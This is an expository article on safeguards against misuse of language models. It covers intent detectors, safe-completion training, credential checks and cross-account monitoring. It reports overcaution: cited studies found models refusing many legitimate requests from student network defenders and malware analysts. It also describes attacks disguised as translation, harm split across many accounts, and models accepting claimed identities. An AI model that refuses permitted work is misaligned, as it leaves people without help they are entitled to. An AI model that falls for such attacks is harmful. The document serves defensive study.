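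A detector then compares the framing of a new prompt with the framings of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the new prompt if its framing is unusual. The better of two versions was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector. At its threshold, it would flag about one in twenty similar harmless prompts, which is far too many for a busy service to refuse outright. Asking for a translation is also common, so the detector may be weakest against attacks disguised as translation tasks.

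SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of an October 2026 conference talk, describes a classifier that separately predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and what framing it uses. Automated agents keep attacking the classifier, and a retrained version replaces the current one only if the new version still catches enough attacks and keeps false alarms within a set limit. The abstract gives no figures. Separate predictions could be useful for moderation because a company could let a model label hate speech it is given but not write new examples.

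### Judging what the answer would do

In August 2025, OpenAI published safe-completion training, a method that moves most of the judgement from the user's intent to the output. It teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety policy. Yuan and colleagues first train the model on examples of three kinds of response: full answers to harmless requests, general information without operational detail when a topic is restricted, and otherwise refusals that give a reason and some alternatives.

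OpenAI also changed the policy behind the training. Its earlier policy on illicit behaviour was based on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier.

In the second stage, the model receives the reward mentioned in the first section, r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's interests. With some invented scores, the reward works like this:

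| Answer | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A small safety violation can raise the combined score if it makes the answer much more helpful, so safety isn't an absolute limit. In this example, the overly detailed answer's safety score would have to fall below about 0.67 before the safer explanation scored higher overall.

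OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The hardest were dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model answered dual-use requests more safely and slightly more helpfully than the refusal-trained model. Human reviewers, who judged a separate sample without reading OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%.

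The difference between released models was larger. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, though the two models differ in much more than safety training. GPT-5's failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In the controlled comparison, safe answers to malicious prompts gained more than a point on a four-point scale of helpfulness. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a similar benefit by adding explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals, without changing which prompts are refused.

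A safeguard that judges the output can still consider intent. OpenAI's graders read the prompt as well as the answer. Its policy treats a stated bad purpose as grounds for refusal, but a stated good purpose doesn't make restricted content permissible. This asymmetry makes sense because an attacker has far more reason to invent a good purpose than a bad one.

For transformation tasks, the graders also need to see the prompt, because a grader that read only the answer would penalise the court translator. Yuan and colleagues don't report results for translation separately, so it isn't known whether safe-completion training handles these tasks better than refusal training does.

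### Faked purposes and honest professionals

The main objection to judging intent is that users can lie about it. Wybitul points out that safeguards infer a request's context almost entirely from what the user types, and an attacker can make all of that up. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) reports that models may accept a claimed identity without evidence, but this gave users no new privileges where separate permission controls remained in force.

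A safeguard that distrusts every explanation would hurt honest users. Campbell and colleagues studied requests from student network defenders and found that the models refused 28.7% of those that contained words such as "exploit" but didn't mention permission. The models refused 50.0% of requests that contained such words and also mentioned permission or the student's role. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, which often means classifying a suspicious file.

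A user's claim to have permission can be evidence of misuse and still be a poor reason to refuse, just as most of an accurate filter's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that 60% of attackers claim permission but only 10% of honest users do. The claim then raises the probability of misuse sixfold, but only to about 6 in 10,000, so more than 99.9% of the people who make the claim are honest.

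Campbell and colleagues nevertheless want models to analyse intent, using longer conversations and training based on mistaken refusals. They argue that the models in their study reacted to how much a request resembled harmful ones, without reasoning about its purpose. Their evidence comes from classifiers trained to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used the overall meaning of a request scored 0.827, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only security terms and claims of permission scored 0.572. So the models weren't simply matching keywords, but this doesn't show that better reasoning could separate a defender from an attacker who sends the same words.

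### Harm that no single answer contains

Judging the output has a different weakness, because it misses harm that depends on the audience. A newspaper and a recruiter who request a translation of the same extremist leaflet would get the same text, so an output filter cannot distinguish between them.

Harm can also be spread over many answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the full set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance, and covers cases in which no single message is harmful but the combination is. If the bakery's assistant revealed only how much salt was in the house cake, nobody could bake the cake from that, but someone who collected the amount of every ingredient could.

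Supporters of judging output can fairly reply that judging intent fails here too, since each question about an ingredient has an innocent purpose. Neither approach works when the evidence isn't in the conversation, so some researchers propose looking for it elsewhere.

### Verified access

Wybitul proposes that developers verify who their users are. They would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each requires. In biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, some laboratory protocols might require an identity check, and the most sensitive topics might require a biosafety certificate. The system would check which category an answer belongs to and whether the user has the right credential. If the user lacks it, the system can refuse and explain how to get verified or, in doubtful cases, answer and keep a closer record.

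*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly suggests verifying users' identities, following the "know your customer" rules for banks. Verification can only help honest users when the model currently refuses their request, because they can still accept the refusal, but it adds a burden when the model currently answers. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for everything related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul did not test it.

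A credential doesn't show what a user intends to do with an answer. A certified biologist can still misuse one, though a record linking the answer to a name should discourage misuse. The record also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and some countries may not offer the required certificates. A court could vouch for its translators fairly easily, but a volunteer who translates threatening letters for refugees may have nobody to vouch for her.

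The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to check when people run it privately. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a single model with some abilities locked behind a secret key. Its demonstrations include a new language and invented facts that are available only with the key. But the key would work for anyone who had it, even if it had been given to someone else.

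### Monitoring across accounts

Monitoring can provide context without asking users for documents. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that links related activity from different accounts. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score, and the software then groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they are part of an attack.

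In simulated traffic, this monitor caught cyberattacks spread across accounts about 30% earlier than an ordinary one, with almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage narrowed as innocent traffic grew very large, and real services have far more innocent traffic than the simulations did. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts. This result may be more relevant to disguised translation requests, since an attacker who finds a framing that works is likely to use it again.

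Grouping similar requests doesn't establish who is behind them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a defender cannot tell from requests alone who is combining the answers, and also needs something like reliable links between identities or control over how people use the answers. If a newspaper, a court and a recruiter all submit the same leaflet for translation, a monitor that groups requests by meaning would put all three together. The group might justify a closer look at the accounts, but blocking the whole group would stop the newspaper and the court as well as the recruiter.
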